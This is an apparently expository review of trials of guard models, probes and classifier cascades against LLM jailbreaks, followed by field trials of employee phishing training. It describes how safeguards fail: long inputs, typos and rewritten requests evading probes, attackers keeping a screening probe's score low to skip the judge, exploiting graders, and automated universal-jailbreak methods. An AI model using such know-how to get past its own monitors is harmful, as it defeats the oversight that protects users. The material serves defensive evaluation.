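Input length alone can cause this problem. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short cybersecurity requests and tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks, because a short harmful request had almost no effect on the average. A new design that used the highest score from any short stretch of the input missed 3%.

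According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), ordinary typos can also break probes, even when the guarded model's reading of the user's intent stays the same. A typo greatly changes the activations at the affected token, but the effect fades quickly over the following tokens. Averaging over neighbouring tokens may therefore help, while a probe that reads only one position is more vulnerable.

Harmful requests were even harder to detect when another language model had rewritten them. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42% of the requests rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text monitor, missed 21%. They found that sending the least certain cases to a text monitor improved overall accuracy, but acknowledged that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

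A probe also needs access to the guarded model's activations, so a company that rents a chatbot through an online service usually can't add one. A developer has to train a new probe for each new model, because a probe's weights fit only the model it was trained on. Developers with full access do use probes. Google has put them into Gemini, and SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's monitoring system inspects a model's activations at every token it produces.

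Most of the evidence for probes still comes from recorded attacks. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked against their model, and estimated that the probe would have cut the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 forbidden behaviours, the probe missed at least one successful attack. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not learn what the probe would miss.

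## Trials of small guards against skilled people and frontier models

Anthropic has paid people to break its guards to test them against attackers who can adapt. It started with a very strict prototype and moved on to smaller, more practical systems. Uber has used frontier models to attack a guard for its customer-facing AI agents.

### A strict prototype

In the first trial, published in January 2025, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got all ten answered. They estimate that 183 people took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the guards blocked them at least three times.

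To score the answers, the researchers had a model without safety training answer the same questions and listed the key points it made. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer earned at least half of that model's average score. For most of the trial, participants could submit a set of answers, find out which had passed, and try once more.

None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, and nine passed more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed more than five, and the best participant passed six by combining several reports.

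The headline figure of "over 3,000" hours of red teaming is cautious, since it is close to the bottom of the estimated range. The best estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers worked out the hours from usage logs and adjusted them using participants' own reports, which they acknowledge may have made the estimate too high.

The prototype's guards were as large as the model they protected, so this trial did not test a small guard. They also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a guard that blocks that much will stop some attacks without recognising them. The trial shows that a large guard can withstand skilled people for thousands of hours if its operator accepts that many false alarms.

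Many of the successful attacks were also less alarming than their scores suggest. According to Sharma and colleagues, the best ones mostly exploited the scoring, either by asking a milder version of the question or by eliciting a very long answer that picked up points. None of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unguarded models.

One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a software fault that released up to 128 tokens after the output guard had flagged the answer. They did not count it against the guard, which is fair in a study of classifiers, though someone attacking a real product would benefit from the leak whatever its cause.

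Only four reports passed on the hardest question, while more than 30 passed on the easiest. The same guard would have looked much weaker in a trial with only questions like the easiest one.

To estimate how much the guards would hinder a novice, Sharma and colleagues assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of making a weapon, and otherwise gets partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This estimate favors the guards, because an attack that works on one question is more likely to work on the next, and a determined person could look elsewhere for whatever is missing.

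### A smaller guard and a public challenge

The researchers then built guards from Claude 3.5 Haiku to protect the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They limited these guards to chemical weapons and gave them many more examples of harmless requests. Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers (2025) reports that about 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the guards and 4.4% with them.

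Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or 19 conversations, which is too few to be statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so chemists and chemistry students are most likely to notice these guards.

A guard smaller than the model it protects can therefore stop most attacks at a tolerable false-positive rate, at least in a static test that included some prompts designed to get around guards. However, the researchers used their collection of jailbreak attempts to choose the guards' thresholds, which may have slightly inflated the measured performance.

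A public challenge in February 2025 let attackers adapt. For a week, anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours of work. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

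These two results can't establish that the prototype was stronger, though it may well have been, given how much it refused. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in its longer trial, but if people find one every 3,700 hours on average, they will still find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The two trials also had different participants and questions.

### Four systems compared

Further testing exposed weaknesses in using separate guards for input and output, so Cunningham and colleagues built three new systems and ran bounty programmes on these and their own version of the older pair. Each programme used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A weakness counted as serious if an attack got answers to at least six questions, each scoring at least half as much as an unguarded model's answer.

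| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per thousand attempts | Added computation (older pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of guards | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

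The cascade with a probe had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses and used by far the least compute, although it refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the cascade would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The worst attacks also became rarer. Four of the 13 weaknesses found in the older pair worked on all eight questions, and the people who found them reported taking 27 hours on average. The exchange classifier had one such weakness, which took 100 hours to find. Nobody found one in the cascade with a probe in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, and the one serious weakness discovered there took 30 hours to find.

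The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The guarded model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. For the two cascades, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with scoring guides. The larger prize and the extra help should have made weaknesses easier to find, so they don't explain the falling rates. The new questions could have raised or lowered the rates.

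Chance is a bigger problem because the counts are so small. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Combining the three newer systems gives better evidence. They had eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate, and a difference that large in their favour would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The ranking among the three is much less certain.

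### Why the cascade costs so little

A false alarm from a guard working alone blocks a user, but in a cascade, a false alarm from the screening model only uses some computation, because a better model then decides whether to block the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore set a low threshold for the screening model, so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal data along with about 10% of all traffic.

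In the two-stage cascade, the screening model cost about a third as much to run as the judging model, which the researchers built from Claude Haiku 4.5. If judging one exchange costs 1 unit, screening 100 exchanges costs about 33 units and judging the ten flagged ones costs 10. The total is 43 units, compared with 100 for sending everything to the judging model. (Newer models and more efficient software accounted for much of the remaining saving in the table.)

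Screening makes up 77% of those 43 units, so it was the obvious place to cut further. A probe uses almost no compute and sent only about 5.5% of exchanges to the judging model, which brings the total to about 5.5 units. That is roughly an eighth of 43, in line with the eightfold reduction the researchers report.

If the probe blocked everything it flagged at that threshold, it would refuse 5.5% of traffic, 110 times as much as the finished system does.

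In a cascade, an attack that the screening model misses never reaches the judging model, so an attacker can succeed by fooling either one. If each catches 98% of the attacks it receives, the cascade catches about 96%. The newer cascade partly compensates for this weakness by basing the final decision on both scores, with a weight of 55% for the probe and 45% for the judging model. An attacker whose exchange is escalated then has to beat the combined score, but one who keeps the probe's score low enough still avoids the judging model.

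### What a million attempts would find

The bounty results leave out the most serious known failures of the two-stage cascade. No participant found an attack that made the guarded model answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't give the number of experts, hours or attempts, so the rate in the table can't include these failures.

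The footnote matters because the rate of 0.00878 per thousand covers only what bounty hunters found. A more skilled group with better tools found something worse in the same system, so the low rate may partly reflect who was looking. The researchers don't say whether these experts also attacked the cascade that includes a probe.

Attackers found one serious weakness in that system in about 198,000 attempts, a rate of about five per million. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single discovery, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 28 per million.

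The participants averaged about 114 attempts an hour, so a million attempts would take them nearly 8,800 hours. But a program sending ten requests a second would need only 28 hours, if the operator let it continue.

The program might find far fewer than five weaknesses if it only varied its prompts at random, or far more if it learned from each verdict. The experts' success with automated tools suggests that attacks are most dangerous when people and programs work together.

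### Frontier models against Uber's guard

Uber's trial, described in *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), used AI attackers instead of people. Its guard also has a different job, which is to keep an agent to its intended purpose. A ride-booking assistant, for example, should refuse to give medical advice or reveal confidential information. The guard receives a written list of the kinds of request the agent may handle, called allowed intents, and checks both incoming messages and the agent's answers against it.

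The guard is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. It needs as much memory as a fairly large guard, but its running costs are closer to a small one's. Uber did not train it on attacks and relies on the written instructions, which engineers can change without retraining.

Uber also tried smaller models on requests to one of its agents. The ranges in the table cover three sets of legitimate requests.

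| Model | Legitimate requests approved | General attacks approved | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99–100% | 15% | 95 ms |

The model Uber chose let through the most attacks. Uber preferred it because the others blocked too many customers, and this overblocking probably explains part of their apparent resistance to attacks.

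On a separate benchmark, the guard blocked 97.0% of attacks and wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages. The attacks were static, and many came from templates. The list of allowed intents helped most with harmless requests outside the agent's job, raising the share blocked from 57.3% to 93.5% after one round of revision. A list of forbidden requests, used alone, caught only 14.5% of these harmless requests.

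For the adaptive test, Pal and colleagues used Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Luna as attackers. Attackers that failed could try again over several turns. Some knew only the general design, some also knew the exact guard model and the structure of its instructions, and some had the full list of allowed intents. Even with the list, the most capable attacker failed more than 85% of the time. In all other conditions, the guard blocked at least 90% of attacks.

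Knowing which model the guard was did not further help an attacker that already knew a guard was there. The list helped more, presumably because it let the attacker disguise a forbidden request as an allowed one. Uber considers a leak of the list fairly unlikely to matter in practice, but an operator could reasonably keep the list confidential.

This is encouraging for small guards, since frontier models with inside information still failed most of the time. But the paper describes the whole experiment in one paragraph of an appendix. It doesn't report sample sizes, any limit on the number of turns or results for individual attackers, so readers can't tell how much attack success rose with the attacker's ability.

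The attackers also refused to write between 17% and 71% of first-turn attacks. Pal and colleagues don't explain how they counted these refusals. If they counted them as blocked attacks, a reported rate of 85% would mean that the guard blocked 82% of real attacks when the attacker refused 17% of the time, and only 48% when it refused 71% of the time. If they excluded refusals, the reported rate needs no such correction, but it still doesn't cover attackers without safety training.

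Anthropic's participants had to get detailed answers to most of a set of dangerous questions, while the attackers in Uber's test only had to get past the guard. The stakes also differ, so an 85% block rate that would be alarming for a guard against chemical weapons may be acceptable for one that mainly keeps a travel assistant from writing poems.

### How the trials differ from real attacks

In some ways, the bounty programmes were easier than a real attack. Participants could trigger the guard thousands of times without losing access. In the public challenge, they also learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone who wanted to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also points out that in ordinary use it could watch for people who repeatedly trigger the guards, investigate them and fix any weaknesses they had found.

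Account bans could make a guard that lets few attempts through much harder to beat. If an attacker needed 198,000 attempts, nearly all of them blocked, and the operator closed each account after 100 blocks, the attacker would need about 2,000 accounts. Bans do little against an attacker who finds a method elsewhere and needs only a few attempts to use it. They also can't stop anyone from practising on a private copy of an open model such as Uber's, which helps an attacker more than just knowing the model's name.

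In other ways, participants faced a harder task than real attackers would, or put in less effort. In the prototype trial, people earned their money once an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to improve it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. A government or criminal group could also spend far more than the prizes were worth.

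The narrow subject matter helped the guards. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with a nerve agent, so a guard can be strict about such questions without annoying many users. Cybersecurity is harder because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Anthropic's low refusal rates are therefore weak evidence that a similar guard could cover every dangerous subject with so little inconvenience to ordinary users.

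### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic and Uber also chose the questions, scoring and end date for their own trials. Outside testers have since broken such guards. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the method that Zhu and colleagues tested. This automated method generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, though the effort required varies greatly. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Safeguards in other subjects have improved less evenly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards,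 but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

A less demanding test gave more reassuring results for some developers. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four frontier systems and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of under $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their method, if one existed, would cost more than $14,000.

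In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined known techniques in advance and left out any attack that adapts to its target, including AISI's automated technique. This is an important limitation on their results. They also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which AISI had broken in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain the difference, but so may the AISI experts' ability to change their approach as they went along.

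Public contests let attackers adapt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a November 2026 contest against 24 models, in which the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The lowest rate is about 600 times the rate at which participants found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's cascade with a probe. But Gray Swan counts individual successes, while Anthropic counted only attacks that worked on at least six of eight questions about weapons, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's system is 600 times safer. Gray Swan and FAR.AI also both tested whole systems, so their results reflect both any guards and the guarded model's own refusals.

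## Whether phishing training makes employees harder to deceive

Employers faced a problem similar to that of guard model developers long before guard models existed. Employees have to tell harmful messages from harmless ones, and attackers keep changing the harmful ones. Because employers can test thousands of people at once, they have produced some of the largest experiments on whether training makes people harder to deceive.

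Phishing is an attempt to trick people, usually by email, into doing something unsafe, such as entering a password on a fake website or opening an infected attachment. The lure is the story in the email meant to get the reader to click, such as a parcel delivery, an unpaid parking ticket or a new holiday policy.

Annual awareness training is a compulsory course, usually online, with videos and a quiz. In embedded phishing training, the employer sends staff simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks immediately sees teaching material, on the theory that people learn best just after a mistake. Early studies of embedded training had promising results, but many used volunteers in laboratories, who sometimes spent a quarter of an hour on the material. Trials in real workplaces have had much weaker results.

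### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied both kinds of training at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. In 2023, the centre sent 19,789 employees about one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, using ten lures. It randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page, which was either static or interactive, and either generic or adapted to the email they had clicked. Any click counted as a failure, whether or not the person would have entered a password.

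Employees in the training groups had 9.5% lower odds of clicking than those in the control group, and their average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The trial was large enough that chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the benefit was small and varied from lure to lure.

| Lure | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
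| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training had its best result on the login lure, where it cut clicks by about two-thirds, but few people fell for that lure anyway. It made almost no difference on the vacation policy lure, the most successful of the ten, which matters because a real attacker chooses which lure to send.

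An attacker may also need only one person to click. Suppose ten employees receive the same email and decide independently. If each has a 13.8% chance of clicking, the control group's average across the ten lures, the chance that at least one clicks is 77%. With the training groups' average of 12.0%, the chance is 72%.

The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first email to 56% over the eight months. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and fell for the eighth. Embedded training teaches only the people who click, which is a weakness in its design. About 10% of staff clicked in a typical month, and many of the other 90% were vulnerable to a different lure.

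Annual training made no visible difference to how often employees clicked. Every employee had to take the course, so Ho and colleagues had no untrained group and instead compared people by how long ago they had finished it. Earlier research suggests that scores on security quizzes rise after a course and fall back within months, so recent trainees should have clicked less. Instead, the odds of clicking were 0.2% lower for every extra 30 days since the course, a difference that was not statistically significant. This comparison would miss a benefit that never fades, but the quiz results make such a benefit unlikely.

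### What employees did with the training pages

Employees spent little time on the embedded training. More than half of the 15,332 sessions ended within ten seconds. Depending on the kind of page, 37% to 51% lasted no measurable time, although software that blocks scripts may account for some of these. Employees completed only 24% of sessions. Fatigue alone does not explain the low rate, because it was 23% for people new to the training and 24% for people who had seen it before.

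The most hopeful result is that, among employees assigned to interactive training, those who had completed at least one session had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than those who had completed none. The relative difference in click rates is slightly smaller. If 10% of those who completed no sessions click, about 8.3% of those who completed at least one do. The comparison is with other people in the interactive groups, not with the control group.

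Employees chose whether to finish the interactive training, so the training may not be what made the finishers safer. Someone who answers every question after an embarrassing mistake may be more careful with email in general. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because people who finished a static page did no better than those who left it early. But finishing a static page only required clicking a button at the bottom, while finishing an interactive session required answering every question. The people who finished the interactive version may therefore have been unusually careful.

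Comparing the randomly assigned groups is fairer, and it shows no sign that interactive training worked better. With the ten lures weighted equally, the two interactive groups clicked on 11.9% and 12.1% of emails, and the two static groups clicked on 12.0% and 12.2%. But so few people finished the interactive exercise that even a real benefit to them would hardly change their group's average. The exercise might still help if employers could get more people to complete it.

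The small benefit probably came from the reminder that phishing exists rather than the lesson, since four different pages had nearly the same effect and most people closed them within seconds. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of a smaller group of employees, supports this explanation. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, employees who received embedded training did no better than those who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again.

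### A company where trained employees clicked more

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports an earlier trial with a worse result, at a large company whose businesses include logistics, finance and transport. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. A random half saw a training page if they fell for one. The page, which they didn't have to read, explained what had happened and offered a video and quizzes.

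The half of employees with training clicked 3,593 times, on roughly 6.1% of the emails, while the half without it clicked 3,087 times, on roughly 5.2%. Employees with training also went on to do something dangerous, such as submitting a password, 27% more often.

Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a survey after the trial, 43% of respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. The survey is weak support because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed it, and their answers were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether those who felt safe had clicked more.

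Ho and colleagues suggest that the format of the training may be to blame, since this company used a mostly static page. In their own trial, employees who completed several static sessions became more likely to click. But only people who fail repeatedly can complete several sessions. The static groups as a whole also did better than the control group, by about as much as the interactive groups did. Format alone therefore doesn't explain why the two trials disagree. Both were large and randomised, so the effect of a training page may be small enough for differences between workplaces to reverse it.

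The training page did not reduce clicks overall, but warnings did when the same company tested them. The company randomly assigned employees to see no warning above the simulated emails, a single line saying that the email looked suspicious, or a longer warning listing the reasons. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times. The group with short warnings clicked 1,427 times, nearly two-thirds fewer, and the group with detailed warnings clicked 1,289 times.

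The warnings had an unrealistic advantage, because the company put them only on simulated phishing emails. A real filter would also flag some harmless messages, and people who see many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings. Still, Ho and colleagues conclude that technical measures are probably a better use of money than training. One of their examples is a password manager that fills in a password only on the correct website, which protects people even after a phishing email has fooled them.

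### Easy and hard lures

In both of those trials, the embedded training reached only people who had clicked, and they could ignore it. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training, given before the phishing test, on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. One group watched lectures and took a quiz, another also practised on about 20 sample emails, and a control group had no training until after the trial. Each person then received one simulated phishing email.

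| Group | People | Clicked | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Lectures | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lectures and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

Training had no statistically significant effect on clicks (p = 0.450) or on reports (p = 0.417). The study's title overstates this result, which is imprecise because the company allowed only a small control group. Trained employees had a click rate 0.7 percentage points higher than the control group's, but with 462 people in that group, the 95% interval runs from roughly 2 points lower to 3.5 points higher. The trial therefore can't rule out a benefit of 1.7 points, the size found at UC San Diego Health, but it is evidence against a large one.

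The difficulty of the lure had a much clearer effect. Security staff rated the 19 emails on the Phish Scale, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The scale combines the number of warning signs in an email, such as spelling mistakes or a suspicious address, with how well the story fits the recipient's work. A hard lure has few warning signs and a story that fits well. Employees clicked on 7.0% of easy lures, 8.7% of medium ones and 15.0% of hard ones.

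Training may have helped more against hard lures than easy ones, with a difference in effect of 9 to 10 percentage points. Part of that difference arose because trained employees apparently clicked more on easy emails. The estimate also depends on very few people. If the lures were spread evenly, only about 167 people in the control group received a hard one. The result is too uncertain to rely on, but it deserves a larger trial, especially now that language models can write lures without the usual mistakes.

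Lure quality mattered even more at UC San Diego Health, where average click rates ranged from 1.8% for the password reset lure to 30.8% for the vacation policy lure. This 29-point difference was 17 times the average effect of training. Switching from the weakest lure to the strongest multiplied the odds of a click by about 24, compared with about 1.1 for going without training.

Comparing the best and worst of ten lures exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but even the third-weakest and third-strongest differed by 11 points, more than six times the effect of training. Something besides topic also mattered, since the vacation policy lure fooled four times as many people as the benefits enrolment lure, though both were about staff benefits.

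### Results without an untrained group

The most positive recent result comes from Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of one European holding company through 12 months of simulated phishing. Anyone who fell for an email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The share of emails that succeeded dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

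Tóth and colleagues attribute the fall to the training, and compulsory courses may well work better than optional pages. But every employee was in the programme, so nobody knows how much the rate would have fallen without it.

Click rates can also fall because the lures became easier to recognize. In the control group at UC San Diego Health, which had no embedded training, 31.0% of employees clicked on the vacation policy lure and only 3.4% on the login lure. A company that sent the first lure in January and the second in December could report a reduction of almost 90% even if its employees had learned nothing. A control group that receives the same lures in the same months solves this problem, because an easier lure lowers both groups' click rates and only the difference between them counts as the effect of training.

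The 31 lure templates in the European study varied just as widely, with success rates from 0% to 36.0%, and different groups received different templates. The monthly rate was also lowest in August, when many employees were on holiday and ignored their email. Hiring raised the rate, since new employees accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks at times when they made up less than 10% of staff. That could mean experienced staff had learned from the training, or only that newcomers don't yet know what a normal company email looks like.

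Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who fell for one email did not do so again. This is not evidence that immediate feedback works, although they present it that way, because most of those people would not have fallen for a second email anyway. Overall, 5.1% of the emails succeeded, and each person received at most ten. If everyone had a constant 5.1% chance of falling for each of ten emails and never learned anything, 78% of those who fell for any would fall for exactly one.

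*A Systematic Review of Residual Risk in Cybersecurity Awareness Training* covers 26 studies and reports that susceptibility to phishing after training was often above 10%. This figure also needs careful interpretation, because a 10% rate could be a good result against the vacation policy lure but a poor one against the password reset.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, tried to compensate statistically for the lack of a control group. They analysed 17 campaigns that sent 192,840 simulated emails to 19,341 employees at a large American university. Everyone who clicked saw a teaching page. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not.

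Employees who clicked last time can be more likely to click again simply because some people are more careless than others, even if clicking isn't habit-forming and the teaching page doesn't backfire. Suppose a quarter of employees always have a 30% chance of clicking and the rest always have a 6% chance. Those who clicked last time will then click next time 21% of the time, and the others 11%, because the group that clicked contains a larger share of the careless people.

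Hydari and colleagues adjusted for such lasting differences and for each person's earlier clicks and reports. They estimate that clicking and then seeing the page raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. If the true figure is at the low end, differences between people account for 85% to 90% of the apparent effect. The range is wide because no adjustment can fully capture how careful someone is.

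Even a precise estimate would not show whether the page itself helps, because everyone at this university who clicked also saw it. Clicking on a fake email that turns out to be harmless may make people bolder, and the page may partly counteract this. Testing this would require a group who click but see no page, like the control groups at the medical centre and the logistics company.

The estimated effect was 4.1 points when the next email shared no persuasion techniques with the previous one, and 11.1 points when it used the same ones. The effect almost disappeared after pages that both explained the emotions or mental shortcuts the email had exploited and urged people to report suspicious messages. This suggests how to write such pages, but the university did not assign them at random. Pages about emotions and shortcuts followed only lures that appealed to curiosity, so the lures may explain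 part of the difference.

### Knowledge and behaviour

Training teaches people about phishing. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 69 studies. It measures effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally vary.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
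| Knowledge, attitudes and similar | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 |
| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.02 means that the average trained person knows more than about 85% of untrained people, and an effect of 0.36 means that they behave more safely than about 64%. The interval for behaviour includes zero, so the studies don't establish that training changes behaviour.

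Prümmer and colleagues go further, describing "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour". The interval doesn't support that either, because it also includes effects as large as 0.80, which would be substantial. According to *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, a summary of the work on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, the figure of 0.36 comes from studies that compared separate groups of people. Some of the behaviour studies relied on what people said they did, which may make the training look more effective than it was. The method of training, such as games, presentations or discussion, made no significant difference.

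The meta-analysis's literature search ended in August 2023, before the results from UC San Diego Health and the financial technology company appeared. The 9.5% reduction in odds at UC San Diego Health is equivalent, by a standard formula, to an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations, roughly a sixth of the meta-analysis's average effect on behaviour.

Phishing training improves knowledge much more than behaviour, perhaps because people who can recognise a phishing email don't always stop to check for one. In a quiz, they know that some of the messages are fake and have nothing else to do. At work, they may open dozens of emails between other tasks, and nearly all of them are real. The meta-analysis did not test this explanation.

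### How one report can protect everyone else

Employees can also protect one another, even when training does little for each of them. If one person reports a phishing email quickly, the security team can delete it from other inboxes and block the website it leads to.

Sending the same phishing email to more people helps the defender, because it raises the chance that at least one of them will report it. In the financial technology trial, 9.6% of people reported the email they received. At that rate, if recipients decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 64% with ten recipients and over 99.9% with a hundred.

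At least one of a hundred recipients will almost certainly click, so employees need to report phishing emails quickly. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimate that a phishing campaign reaching 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, very probably including one in the first five minutes.

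Rozema and Davis checked whether each email was reported before anyone clicked on it. They call this "inoculation", a word that more often means exposing people to weakened examples of manipulation. The report came first for 52.9% of the 17 emails that had both reports and clicks. In those cases it typically came about half an hour earlier, so a security team would have to act quickly, probably with automated tools, to prevent the first click. A slower response could still protect people who had not yet opened the email.

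Training did not clearly make the report more likely to come first. It came first for 66.7% of emails in the control group, 75% in the group with lectures and 28.6% in the group that also did exercises. With so few emails, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Employee reporting also detected real attacks. During the last five months of the logistics company's trial, employees' reports identified 252 large phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails, that the company's filter had let through. About 68% of all reports were correct, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. An automated system handled most reports, leaving staff to check only about 1.5 a day. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the 15 months.

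The protection depends on many people receiving the same message. If an attacker writes a different email for each person, a report about one may not help the security team find the others. When an email goes to only one employee, no one else can report it first, and at the financial technology company's average rates, that employee would be slightly more likely to click on it than to report it.

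## Whether non-experts can be trained to resist more persuasive opponents

The workplace trials mostly compared kinds of training and kinds of lure. They provide little evidence on whether some people are easier to fool than others, or whether a more capable persuader fools more people. For models, researchers combine both factors into one number, the capability gap. No such formula exists for people, but psychologists and security researchers have studied susceptibility and persuader capability separately, and a few have tested whether training helps people who face an AI persuader.

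### Resistance and discernment

Training can make people more resistant, meaning they say no more often whoever is asking, or more discerning, meaning they are better at telling manipulation from honest advice. The two are easy to confuse. Someone who deletes every email will never fall for phishing, but they show no discernment, and neither does a guardrail model that blocks everything.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, explain how signal detection theory separates the two. A common measure of discernment is

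d′ = z(share of true items accepted) − z(share of false items accepted)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The table gives invented results for one person judging news headlines.

| | False headlines rejected | True headlines rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
| After training that improves discernment | 75% | 20% | 1.52 |
| After training that only raises suspicion | 75% | 35% | 1.06 |

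Both kinds of training look equally good on a test that contains only false headlines. Most of the workplace results have the same weakness, because employers counted clicks on simulated phishing emails but didn't count the genuine emails that staff wrongly ignored.

### Age, intelligence and prior knowledge

Older people usually know more about the world but reason more slowly, so age could plausibly help or hurt their ability to spot phishing. Laboratory results are mixed. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* (Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues, 2024) cites one earlier experiment in which older people were worse at telling phishing emails from safe ones, and another in which they detected more of the phishing. In field experiments with simulated phishing, older people have consistently been more vulnerable.

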